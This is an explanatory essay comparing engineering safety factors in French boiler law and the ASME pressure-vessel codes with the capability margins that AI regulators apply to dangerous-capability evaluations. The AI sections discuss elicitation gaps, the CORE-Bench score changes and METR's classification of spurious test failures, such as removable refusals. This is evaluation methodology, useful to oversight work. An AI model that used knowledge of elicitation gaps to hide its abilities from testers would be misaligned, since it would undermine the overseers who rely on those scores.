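# Safety factors in building and pressure-vessel codes as a precedent for AI capability margins

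## Safety factors in engineering and capability margins in AI

A factor of safety is the strength of a part divided by the load that its designer expects it to carry. Engineering codes, the technical rules that many governments write into law, require boilers, pressure vessels and buildings to meet a stated factor, so that an unusual load or a weak piece of steel does not immediately cause a collapse. Similarly, some AI developers and regulators now want a model's score on a test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, to stay a certain distance below the level at which the ability would become a danger. Engineers have long experience of setting such margins by rule, but AI regulators have very little, and their tests often miss part of what a model can do.

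### Load, strength and the factor of safety

If a steel rod breaks under a load of 10 tonnes, its strength is 10 tonnes. If its owner may hang no more than 2 tonnes from it, its factor of safety is 10 divided by 2, or 5. US safety rules for construction work, as FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 29. Labor § 29.1926.32 Definitions* reproduces them, define the factor the same way, as the ratio of a part's breaking strength to the "actual working stress or safe load when in use". Because load and strength share a unit, the factor is a pure number, as an engineer's blog post, *Factors of safety* (2025), points out. The rod's factor is 5 whether the loads are measured in tonnes, pounds or newtons.

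A code limits stress, which is load divided by the area of metal that carries it, because it cannot list a separate load limit for every thickness of rod. If the rod has a cross-section of 2 square centimetres, it breaks at a stress of 5 tonnes per square centimetre. This is the tensile strength of the steel, and it is the same for thicker and thinner rods of that steel. Dividing it by a required factor of 5 gives an allowable stress of 1 tonne per square centimetre, the highest stress that the code permits in normal service. A designer who wants to hang 6 tonnes can then calculate, without breaking any rods, that the job needs 6 square centimetres of steel.

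A part can fail in several ways, which engineers call failure modes. Under a heavy enough pull, steel stretches permanently before it breaks, and the stress at which this begins is its yield strength. If the rod carries 2 tonnes, yields at 6 and breaks at 10, it has a safety factor of 3 against permanent stretching and 5 against breaking. A pressure vessel can burst, buckle, crack after many cycles of filling and emptying (fatigue), or snap with little warning when the metal is cold (brittle fracture). The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, observes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, so a design may need one factor for permanent deformation and another for fatigue.

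The safety factor that a given rod has and the factor that a code requires are separate numbers. Suppose the code requires a factor of 5 and the load is 2 tonnes. The supplier has no rod that breaks at exactly 10 tonnes, so the builder buys one that breaks at 12, and the realised factor is 6. Twenty years later, rust has reduced the rod's strength to 8 tonnes. The realised factor is now 4, so the rod no longer complies, even though the code hasn't changed. The law sets only the required factor, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose code covers boilers and pressure vessels, later renamed the design margin.

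The name "design margin" is a little misleading, because ASME's figure is a ratio and most people would take a margin to be a difference. Hansson uses "safety factor" for a multiplier and "safety margin" for an added amount, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. The rod has a factor of 5 and a margin of 8 tonnes, but the two are equivalent only at its present load. For a load of 20 tonnes, a factor of 5 means a strength of 100 tonnes, while a margin of 8 tonnes means a strength of only 28 tonnes, or a factor of 1.4.

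Hansson takes five reasons for so much spare strength from standard accounts of structural mechanics. Loads may be higher than foreseen, materials may be worse, the theory of the failure mechanism may be imperfect, there may be an unknown failure mechanism, and somebody may make a mistake. In his encyclopedia entry, *Safety Factors*, Hansson classes the first two as variability, which engineers can often describe with statistics, and the other three as genuine uncertainty. Statistics help much less with those three, because a calculation can hardly account for the chance that it is itself wrong.

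### Tested ability and the capability threshold

In AI, the concern is with general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, which can write programs, answer scientific questions and operate software. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in such a model at which extra duties or safeguards apply. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) places it where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. One of its examples is a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Testers cannot have an amateur try to build one, so they set substitute tasks, such as exam questions on how to synthesise a pathogen, and choose a score to represent the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to good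 practice in such testing, recommends setting the threshold while designing the test, to avoid disputes about it once the results are in.

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work testers do through prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most the model can do. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, published elicitation guidelines that separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if, for example, the surrounding software cuts off part of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds but a small amount of retraining would remove the refusal, or the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget unused. METR recommends that testers repair such failures or count the run as a success. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR described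 its recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what it can do with better elicitation. An example came to light in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data. The team that runs the test first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5, using the team's standard scaffold (the tools and instructions that surround a model while it works). The score rose to 78%, the team reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Correcting marking errors, some of which had penalised right answers reached by unexpected methods, and dropping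 one impossible task raised it to 95%. Of the 53-point increase, 36 points are elicitation gap and 17 come from repairs to the test.

The 36-point gap would have been hard to predict from other models. Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points from the same change of tools, and Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with Claude Code than with the old scaffold. The gap also varies between tests of the same model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) measured how long a task Opus 4.5 can complete and found that Claude Code did no better than METR's default scaffold.

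Like tools, the number of tokens a model may use on each task can create a gap. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that one recent model could handle hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 4 hours with 50 million. (AISI counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds 80% of the time.) Given such results, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score may reflect the set-up of the test rather than the model. More tokens do not always help, since AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual token budget on a set of medical questions.

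A capability margin is a required distance between a model's tested ability and a capability threshold, meant to cover the elicitation gap. METR (2024) suggested one in an early testing protocol, to allow for dangerous abilities that later enhancements might unlock. The developer might make those enhancements before the next round of tests, or outsiders might, especially if they had stolen the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Developers can get a similar effect by setting the threshold low. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, gives conservative thresholds as one remedy for imperfect elicitation. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

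The European Union has also adopted the idea in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with its AI Act. Providers that sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code commit to applying a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation in the tests, gains in ability after the assessment and circumvented safeguards. It must also be "appropriate" for the risk, but the chapter gives no number.

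### How the two compare

A rod is safe while its load *L* stays below its strength *S*. With a required safety factor *n*, the engineering rule is *L* ≤ *S*/*n*. An AI model stays below the danger level while its tested ability *C*, plus any gain the test missed, stays below the threshold *T*. The AI rule is *C* ≤ *T* − *m*, where the margin *m* should be at least as large as the missed gain.

CORE-Bench scores can illustrate a capability margin, although the benchmark does not measure dangerous capabilities. Suppose the threshold were a score of 80 and the margin 35 points.

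| | Rod | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay low | Load: 2 tonnes | Tested ability plus unseen gain: 42 + 36 = 78 |
| The level it must not reach | Strength: 10 tonnes | Capability threshold: 80 |
| Required reserve | Factor of 5 | Margin of 35 points |
| Highest value permitted | Load of 2 tonnes | Test score of 45 |

Opus 4.5 would have passed with its score of 42. The better tools would have raised the score to 78, still just under the threshold, and the corrected marking would have raised it to 95, over the threshold. A margin sized only for elicitation doesn't account for faults in the test, much as a safety factor sized only for overloads wouldn't account for bad steel.

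The comparison is inexact even at this stage, because the two kinds of tester measure opposite sides of the inequality. A boiler's maker tests strength. Engineers may break samples of the plate or carry out a proof test, which means loading the finished object beyond its service load to show that it holds. A rod that holds 10 tonnes has a strength of at least 10 tonnes, and its maker needs that lower bound. The AI tester measures capability, which has to stay low, and so would want an upper bound for safety. But a model that solves 42 tasks out of 100 can solve at least 42, and AISI accordingly treats a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the test stopped. Careless work also errs in different directions. A badly clamped steel sample tends to break early, which makes the steel look weaker than it is, whereas a badly equipped model fails early and looks safer than it is.

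More effort narrows this difference but does not remove it. Shah and colleagues see no clear point at which elicitation is complete, because there will always be another way to improve a model's performance. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) goes further, stating that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. The threshold, which corresponds to strength in engineering, is even less certain. Experts set it by reasoning about who might misuse a model and how, and they have no equivalent of pulling a sample apart to measure its strength.

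### Three kinds of rule

Engineering codes offer three kinds of rule that a law on capability margins might copy. The simplest is a fixed factor, such as 5, that every object of a given class has to reach. Load and resistance factor design (LRFD), now common in building codes, multiplies each load and reduces each strength by its own factor. The code's writers calibrate those factors so that the calculated chance of failure is close to a target. A performance-based code states the result a design must achieve, such as letting everyone escape a burning building in time, and leaves the means to the designer.

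Safety factors all rest on what engineers know about loads and failures, though how much they need to know varies. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) remark in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that in mature fields, judging whether a risk is acceptable may be as easy as looking up a value in a standard that the legislator has approved. They see no such shortcut for general-purpose AI.

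Regulators have, however, sometimes set safety factors despite gaps in their knowledge. Three of Hansson's five reasons for a safety factor concern things that engineers do not know. His encyclopedia entry also gives an example from toxicology. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed limiting food additives to one hundredth of a dose that did no harm to laboratory animals. Regulators still widely use the factor of 100, although nobody knows how harm varies with dose at very low doses, so nobody can say exactly how much safety it provides. Lehman and Fitzhugh could at least start from a harmless dose measured in animals. With AI, the starting measurement is itself in doubt, and so is the size of any capability gain it may have missed. It is unclear whether the law can set a safety number when how failure happens is so poorly understood.

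## How boiler law first fixed a number

French law set a safety factor for steam boilers in the 1820s, when engineers could explain only some boiler explosions. A boiler was a closed metal vessel over a fire. If the steam tore its wall, much of the hot water inside turned to steam at once, with enough force to wreck a building. High-pressure boilers, which reached France in 1815, usually worked at 5 to 10 times atmospheric pressure. They were two or three times as efficient as ordinary ones, so owners had a strong reason to want them.

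Many boiler explosions had a plain cause, such as worn plates or extra weight that somebody had put on the safety valve (a weighted lid that lifts when the pressure gets too high). Others puzzled the engineers who studied them. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, describes boilers that burst while cooling, or just as the valve opened. One theory was that the opening valve made the water boil up against overheated plates and flash into steam. Rival theories involved hydrogen, electricity or an unusual state of the water.

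### The fivefold test of 1823

In March 1822, after the Paris press reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the French interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of homes, which kept them out of towns. The Paris health council refused to apply the ban. Anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by adding weight to its valve, so the council feared that the ban would threaten every steam engine. The minister gave way and asked the Academy of Sciences for advice.

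The Academy's commission, which included Laplace and Ampère, reported in April 1823. It assumed that workers were the main cause of accidents, so it wanted safety not to depend on them. It proposed a second safety valve out of their reach, and discs of a soft alloy that would melt and release the steam if the boiler grew too hot.

The king's ordinance of 29 October 1823, *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, adopted both devices and required every high-pressure boiler to pass a proof test at five times its working pressure before anyone could sell or use it. The ordinance contains no reason for choosing five. As further protection, it required a boiler room at least 27 times the volume of the boiler, with a wall a metre thick on the side facing the neighbours.

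The mining administration explained the test in its 1825 *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*. The maker filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure with a pump while a state engineer watched. A boiler meant for 2 atmospheres had to hold 10. If it held, the engineer had a copper plate showing the permitted pressure screwed to the boiler, then punched a fleur-de-lis into each screw head.

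Existing boilers were a smaller problem in France than they would have been in Britain. France had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s, as Fressoz notes in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, while Britain already had thousands of boilers. A new standard in Britain would have forced owners to rebuild their boilers, or given them an unfair advantage if the law exempted existing boilers. The French state could write its rule before most of the country's boilers existed. For boilers already in service, the ordinance relied on state engineers, who had to visit at least once a year and seek the withdrawal of any that had become dangerous through age or damage.

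### The thickness formula of 1828

A maker has to choose the thickness of a boiler's plates before the boiler can be built and proof-tested. In 1827 the government's steam-engine commission decided to set the thickness as well.

The commission knew much more about steam than about iron. Members of the Academy had set up a 20-metre glass tube against the tower of a Paris school to find how the pressure of steam rises with its temperature. They had no comparable law for the strength of boiler plate, which varied with the metal's quality and temperature. Engineers tested samples at a "dark red" heat but did not measure the temperature. According to Fressoz, the mining administration also refused to consider the trade's own grades of plate, so it had to require a very large factor of safety.

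The government published the result in July 1828:

*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* the inner diameter in centimetres and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. The formula uses *n* − 1 because the outside air pushes back on the boiler at one atmosphere. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that defined the legal shape of a technical object.

For a boiler 100 centimetres across that works at 5 atmospheres, the first term is 0.018 × 100 × 4, or 7.2 millimetres. Adding 3 gives 10.2 millimetres, which matches the official table.

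The first term contains the factor of safety. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness, so keeping the stress constant requires a thickness proportional to both pressure and diameter. The figure of 0.018 keeps the stress at about 0.29 tonnes per square centimetre. The government instructed makers to use plates that could resist three times the test pressure, and plate boilers were by then tested at three times their working pressure. The factor was therefore 3 × 3, or 9, which implies that the iron broke at about 2.6 tonnes per square centimetre.

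Fressoz gives the factor as 10, reasoning that the plates had to resist twice the pressure of a fivefold test. The two results are close, but the fivefold test no longer applied to these boilers. An ordinance of May 1828 had cut the test to threefold for boilers of rolled copper or iron plate and kept it at fivefold for cast iron.

The second term, the extra 3 millimetres, is a fixed allowance. The instruction justified it as a basic body for the boiler and as compensation for what the plate loses through bending, heat and wear. A fixed amount suits rust better than a multiplier does, because a millimetre of rust takes as much metal from a thin plate as from a thick one. It also makes the real factor of a new boiler higher than 9, especially if the boiler is small:

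| Inner diameter | Working pressure | Thickness for pressure | Fixed allowance | Total thickness | Factor when new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 2 atmospheres | 0.9 mm | 3 mm | 3.9 mm | 39 |
| 100 cm | 5 atmospheres | 7.2 mm | 3 mm | 10.2 mm | about 13 |
| 85 cm | 8 atmospheres | 10.7 mm | 3 mm | 13.7 mm | about 12 |

If each boiler lost 3 millimetres of metal, all three would be down to a factor of 9.

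Makers could not keep thickening the plates, because fire damaged very thick ones. Practical engineers put the maximum at 14 millimetres. At 8 atmospheres, the formula gives that thickness for a boiler about 87 centimetres across, so the state would approve a wider boiler only for a lower pressure.

Existing practice did much to shape the number. The state lowered the proof test from fivefold to threefold because, as its instruction acknowledged, most plate boilers built until then were too thin for a fivefold test but seemed thick enough for a threefold one. A fivefold test could weaken them permanently without bursting them. The state also warned makers not to respond to the lower test by thinning their plates.

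The government also changed how it measured the load. In 1825 it multiplied the full working pressure by five, so a boiler for 2 atmospheres had to hold 10. From 1828 it first subtracted the pressure of the outside air, which left 1 atmosphere to multiply. The same boiler had to hold 5 atmospheres if made of cast iron and 3 if made of plate. For a plate boiler at this pressure, the new definition lowered the test pressure more than the smaller multiple did.

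Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 a mining engineer in the Haut-Rhin, in eastern France, found the melting discs on only 4 of the 20 boilers in his department. Breaches were so common that judges did not consider a breach enough to convict.

The rules also affected how engineers explained explosions. The mining administration left only four of 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848 unexplained. Fressoz is sceptical of this record because the engineers fitted their reports to four accepted causes: an overloaded valve, low water, bad construction and worn plates. They blamed workers for a third of explosions, while British insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for a tenth. A French engineer who found a worn-out boiler had to admit that his own inspections had missed the wear.

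### Britain: inspection without a legal standard

British manufacturers successfully resisted a legal standard for most of the century. Parliament rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817 and did not regulate them until 1852, or boilers on land until 1902. According to Fressoz, the manufacturers argued mainly that inspectors would intrude on private property, that technology was changing too fast for fixed rules, and that an owner already had good reason to avoid an explosion that would destroy his capital. They also thought they knew more about boilers than the scientists did, and members of the Royal Society admitted to Parliament that they lacked practical knowledge.

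In 1854, after a series of disasters, a group of Manchester industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association to deal with explosions before the government did. Their leader, the engineer William Fairbairn, thought that safety depended more on the quality of the metal than on its thickness. The association advised a factor of safety of 5, about half the French figure. It also sent an engineer to each member's boilers five times a year. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he feared that owners who expected compensation would take less care.

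Few owners joined, and in the 1860s the association had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its care. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. Fairbairn's fear was largely misplaced, since the company put most of its effort into prevention. For each boiler, it charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and only 3 for insurance.

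British insurers' engineers inspected a boiler five times a year and went inside it on one of those visits. They recorded how corrosion was progressing and proposed repairs, and the premium depended mainly on the boiler's age. A French mining engineer inspected a boiler once a year, looked only at the outside and mostly checked that the required devices were present. France relied instead on making new boilers thick enough to survive years of wear.

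### Why France dropped the thickness rule

From the 1860s, French industrialists increasingly blamed the thickness rule for the country's slow industrial growth. Their best argument was that a maker who paid for stronger iron still had to use just as much of it, because the formula depended only on diameter and pressure. Large boilers with an internal furnace needed especially thick plates.

A Belgian decree of 1884 barred boilers from working at more than a quarter of the pressure that would burst any of their parts. This set a required safety factor of 4 and let makers with stronger steel use thinner plates.

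The claim that the French rule made boilers expensive was weaker. British boilers cost 30 to 40 percent less, but at a government inquiry in 1860, French boiler makers attributed the difference to the price of coal, iron and copper and to Britain's larger, better-equipped workshops, not to the rule. The rule may even have encouraged a useful invention. After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside narrow tubes, which need much less metal than a wide drum at the same pressure. Fressoz thinks the emphasis on thickness played an important role in the design.

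In January 1865 a decree abolished the thickness rule and the yearly visits by mining engineers, but kept the requirements for a second safety valve and a water-level gauge. The *Décret du 30 avril 1880* still barred any new boiler from service until it had passed an official test. It also required a yearly inspection, inside and out, but did not specify who should do it. Owners' associations on the Manchester model did some of this work, and by the early twentieth century they covered about 30 percent of French boilers.

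### What the explosion rates show

In the 1860s, according to Fressoz, France and Britain each had about 6 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. British boilers under insurers' inspection had about 2. He also gives yearly rates for four countries in the period 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
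| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The French and British explosion rates for the 1860s are too rough to show that doubling the factor of safety achieved nothing. Nobody took a census of British boilers, so the British rate rests on insurers' estimates of how many there were. France had about 25,000 steam engines, so a rate of 6 per 10,000 means about 15 explosions a year, few enough for chance to affect the rate noticeably. French owners had also adopted high-pressure engines sooner than the British, so their thicker plates may have had to withstand higher pressures. The factor of 5 was only a small association's advice, and many British boilers may have fallen short of it.

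The dates also complicate the comparison, because Fressoz's chart of the two rates starts in 1864, only a year before France abolished its rule. Most of the French boilers in the early figures were probably built to the formula, but by 1882–92 many must have been built without it. Yet the French rate fell from about 6 to 4.8, so France could evidently drop the number without a lasting rise in explosions. The number may still have been useful, because owners' associations had begun inspecting boilers in the meantime, and this may have made up for its loss.

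The evidence for inspection is better, though it has a similar weakness. Insured boilers exploded a third as often as the average, and British explosions fell from the 1870s as insurance spread, even though the country was using more steam. But careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, and insurers could turn away bad boilers. By the 1880s about half of British boilers were insured. If their explosion rate was still 2, the rate for the other half must have been nearly 8, since the national rate was 4.9. Inspection may explain much of that gap, but some of it probably reflects which boilers were insured.

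The American rate was four times the British and French ones. Apart from rules for ships, the United States had no boiler safety standards in the nineteenth century, and its main boiler insurer, founded in Hartford in the 1860s, had too few customers to have much effect. Fressoz also points to the many American boilers in remote sawmills, which were often poorly made and rarely supervised. The contrast suggests that doing very little was dangerous, but we can't tell from it how much a number fixed by law helps compared with inspection.

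### The United States: from steamboats to the 1914 code

In 1830 the House of Representatives asked the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study boiler explosions that nobody could explain. The French Academy had treated the problem as a question of whether a boiler was strong enough to withstand the pressure inside it. The Institute's engineers instead tried to reproduce the strange events that mechanics had described, and built a boiler with a thick glass window to watch the water at extreme temperatures. Their results tended to place responsibility on steamboat owners, as Fressoz reports, and led to an 1838 law on inspecting ships' boilers.

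The steamboat act that Congress passed in 1852 defined a standard boiler, 42 inches across with iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, and allowed it to work at up to 110 pounds per square inch when new. Inspectors rated other boilers, old or new, by their strength compared with this one. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the standard boiler's wall is 9,240 pounds per square inch. If the iron broke at 50,000, the factor of safety was about 5.4 before accounting for the rivet holes, which weakened the plates. The proof test, at one and a half times the working pressure, was much milder than the French one.

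The law did not prevent the worst boiler disaster in the country's history. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* stopped at Vicksburg, on the Mississippi, with a bulging boiler plate. Workers cut out the bulge and riveted a thinner piece of plate in its place in about thirty hours (Thomson 2013, *Learning from Ignorance*). The boat had a legal capacity of 376 passengers and left with more than 2,000 people. A few days later its boilers exploded, and more than 1,500 people died. The official inquiry blamed the repair and low water sloshing in the boilers, although ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* treats the cause as undetermined. A thin patch lowers the whole boiler's factor of safety, whatever factor its original plates had.

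Boilers on land became more numerous and ran at higher pressures. ASME puts the typical pressure rating at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890, and mentions owners who raised the pressure to get more work from their boilers. A boiler with a safety factor of 5 at 30 pounds has a factor of less than 2 at 80. More than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s, and about 100,000 were in service in 1890, which fits Fressoz's rate of 20 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers.

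In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The boiler shot up through the roof, the four-storey building collapsed, and burning coals and broken gas pipes set fire to the wreck. By ASME's count, the explosion killed 58 people and injured 117. The factory was using the old boiler as a backup while a newer one was under maintenance. It had been inspected in December 1904, and the inquiry attributed the explosion to a "hidden defect". Even regular inspection could miss a flaw because, as Thomson notes, inspectors at the time had little to rely on but their eyes.

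Another shoe-factory boiler exploded in December 1906, in nearby Lynn. The governor of Massachusetts demanded prompt action, and a five-member Board of Boiler Rules wrote requirements that the state made law before the end of the decade. The requirements included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers. Ohio drafted its own law in 1911, according to ASME's history of its standards. Companies that sold boilers nationwide now faced the prospect of different rules in every state, and that year ASME set up a committee to write a common code.

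Some boiler makers objected to limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, called ASME's boiler code project propaganda for state control of boiler design and accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. ASME completed the first edition of the code in 1914 and published it the next year as a book of 114 small pages. The code defined a boiler's maximum working pressure and set minimum distances between rows of rivets and minimum capacities for safety valves.

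The 1914 code required a factor of safety of 5 against bursting, the same figure the Manchester association had advised some sixty years earlier. Unlike the French formula, it took the strength of the metal into account, so it allowed higher pressures in boilers made of stronger steel. Engineers did not yet have methods for calculating the chance of an explosion, so neither the French nor the American factor was based on one. Most American states and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law, and ASME has since lowered the factor in several steps.

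## How the pressure-vessel factor fell from 5 to 2.4

In 1925 ASME adopted rules for unfired pressure vessels, which are closed tanks that hold gas, steam or chemicals under pressure but have no fire beneath them. These rules became Section VIII of its boiler code and long required a safety factor of 5 against bursting, the same as the 1914 boiler rules. ASME later lowered the factor to 4 and then to 3.5. It also wrote a second set of rules for makers willing to meet stricter requirements, with a factor of 3 that has since been lowered to 2.4. A vessel built to the stricter rules today may need little more than half the steel that the same vessel needed in 1940.

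### The wartime cut from 5 to 4

The 1943 edition of Section VIII, published as ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), set the allowable stress for rolled steel at one fifth of its tensile strength. A plate that broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch (psi) could carry 11,000 psi. This factor of 5 was partly a reserve for wear, since the foreword gives "a margin for deterioration in service" as one purpose of the rules. For vessels with corrosive contents, ASME also advised adding a uniform thickness, much as the French formula of 1828 had.

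ASME was already linking the factor to inspection. It allowed steel castings, which can contain hidden cavities, only 70% of the normal stress, so their real factor was about 7. According to a note to the stress table, ASME was considering rules for X-raying castings that would set the percentage by how thoroughly the maker had inspected them.

ASME first cut the main factor from 5 to 4 in 1943, to save material during the war, according to *The response of large pressure vessels in the process industries* (2020), a literature review by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. ASME restored the factor to 5 immediately after the war, then lowered it to 4 again in 1951, and it never went back to 5. The main stress table of the 1943 edition still used 5, so the wartime figure probably came from a separate provision.

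An engineer's forum post, *1949 Code Allowables* by jharris3, gives some support for these dates. It lists the allowable stress for one common steel as 13,750 psi in 1943 and 1952 but only 11,000 psi in 1949. If the steel broke at 55,000 psi, the safety factor was 4 in 1943 and 1952 and 5 in 1949. ASME was also saving metal elsewhere. Its *Standards and Certification Chronology* records that in August 1942 the War Production Board, which managed American industry during the war, asked for new pressure ratings for steel pipe flanges to conserve materials.

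The wartime cut was therefore a response to scarcity, and nobody had to show that vessels had become more predictable. By 1951 the case for a factor of 4 was stronger, because the American oil industry had used it since 1934, under a separate code that it wrote jointly with ASME, and owners had several years' experience with the wartime vessels.

### Stress analysis in place of metal

The next reduction, to 3, was made in exchange for more detailed stress analysis. Under the ordinary rules of Section VIII, now called Division 1, a designer calculates one main stress, the hoop stress that acts to split a cylinder lengthwise, and makes the wall thick enough to keep it below the allowable stress. The real stress is higher in some places, such as where a pipe enters the shell or where the domed end meets the cylinder. Division 1 does not require the designer to calculate these local stresses.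 Instead, they are covered by the safety factor and by rules about shape, such as a minimum radius for the curve at the edge of a domed end.

ASME set up a committee to find out whether it could raise the allowable stresses without making vessels less safe. The committee concluded that designers could calculate local stresses in detail and so avoid using "a larger factor which really reflected lack of knowledge" (ASME 1969). It worked first on nuclear vessels, which Section III of the code covers, and returned to ordinary vessels in 1963. ASME published the result in 1968 as Division 2 of Section VIII, with a factor of 3 on tensile strength.

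Detailed calculations give higher stresses than simple ones, so the committee could not compare every result with the old limit. It divided stresses into categories by what happens when the metal starts to yield. ASME calls a stress that balances the pressure a primary stress. The pressure remains after the steel yields, so a primary stress can stretch the wall until it fails. Yielding relieves a secondary stress, such as one caused by uneven heating, because a small permanent stretch lets the hot part expand. A peak stress at a notch causes no noticeable distortion and matters mainly because it can start a fatigue crack.

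Each stress category has its own limit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Structural Design Notes* derive the limits from an idealised steel that keeps stretching at constant stress once it reaches its yield strength. A bar of this steel fails in tension at the yield strength. A rectangular beam can take a calculated bending stress of 1.5 times yield, because its outer surfaces yield first while the core still holds. A secondary stress can reach twice the yield strength before each new load cycle causes more permanent stretching.

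The code sets the basic allowable stress, *S*, at no more than two thirds of the yield strength. It permits *S* for even tension across the wall, 1.5*S* when bending is included and 3*S* when secondary stresses are included too. If *S* is exactly two thirds of the yield strength, these limits are 0.67, 1 and 2 times the yield strength. The factor against failure is 1.5 in tension and in bending but only 1 for secondary stress, whereas the old method used a single factor for all three. The committee accepted no reserve for secondary stress because a little yielding there during an overload does little harm.

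Designers also had to check for fatigue in vessels that would go through many cycles of pressure or temperature. The Pressure Vessel Research Committee, funded by makers and users of vessels, sponsored tests of how many cycles the metal could survive. ASME drew a curve through such results and then lowered it by halving the stress or dividing the number of cycles by 20, whichever gave the lower curve. A Division 2 vessel's total reserve thus came from several checks, including the factor of 3.

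ASME intended the new rules to be at least as safe as the old ones. It thought Division 1 was mostly conservative for ordinary service, so analysis would show where designers could save metal. It also wanted better rules for vessels in severe service, including those with frequent pressure cycles, which a thick wall alone did not protect well.

### Why heating boilers kept 5

The code set a lower safety factor for nuclear reactor vessels than for heating boilers, 3 compared with 5. MIT OpenCourseWare attributes the difference to quality assurance, which covers design analysis, material tests, controls on manufacture and inspection in service. The requirements were much more extensive for nuclear vessels than for heating boilers.

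In-service inspection was probably the weakest of the safeguards accepted in return for a lower safety factor in nuclear vessels, since ASME describes it as usually difficult and sometimes impossible. Safety depended more on what the manufacturer did before the vessel entered service. For a heating boiler, extra plate is likely to cost less than a detailed stress analysis, so the larger factor is a reasonable choice even though engineers could justify a smaller one.

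A code's safety factor is a poor guide to how much its writers feared a failure. A reactor accident could do far more harm than a burst heating boiler, but the reactor vessel had the smaller safety factor because engineers had checked it more closely.

### Better steel and lower factors in 1999 and 2007

Division 1 kept its factor of 4 for almost half a century. *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2*, a 1998 Welding Research Council bulletin, presents the case for 3.5 and reviews burst tests, failure data, materials, welding, inspection and foreign codes. ASME first allowed the lower factor through two code cases, optional rules issued between editions, and then added it to Division 1 itself in July 1999. It made the same change for power boilers.

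*Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), an article in the engineering firm newsletter The Hendrix Group Reporter, summarises ASME's reasons as fifty years of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the study of fracture toughness. Toughness is a metal's ability to resist crack growth, and a steel can be strong but not tough. ASME did not change the factor of 1.5 on yield strength or the limits for metal hot enough to stretch slowly under a steady load.

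ASME lowered the Division 1 factor in 1999 largely to reflect improvements it had already built into that division, whereas makers who chose Division 2 in 1968 had taken on new work in return for a smaller factor. The Division 1 factor had stayed at 4 while the vessels got better, so the real reserve had probably grown over the years, and ASME gave up some of it with the 1999 reduction.

The standard proof test, done with water, used to be at 150% of the maximum working pressure and is at 130% for newer designs. The test pressure is now closer to the working pressure, but the metal undergoes almost the same stress as before because the walls of newer vessels are thinner. For a steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi, the old rules gave an allowable stress of 17,500 psi and a test stress of 26,250 psi. The new rules give 20,000 psi and 26,000 psi.

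ASME lowered the Division 2 factor from 3 to 2.4 in 2007. This brought it into line with European Union rules, which already limited the stress in most steels to 5/12 of tensile strength, or 1/2.4. Britain's vessel standard used 2.35. The Welding Research Council's bulletin had also contributed to proposals to restructure Division 2, with factors that would fall in stages from 3 to as low as 1.8 as design and construction requirements became stricter.

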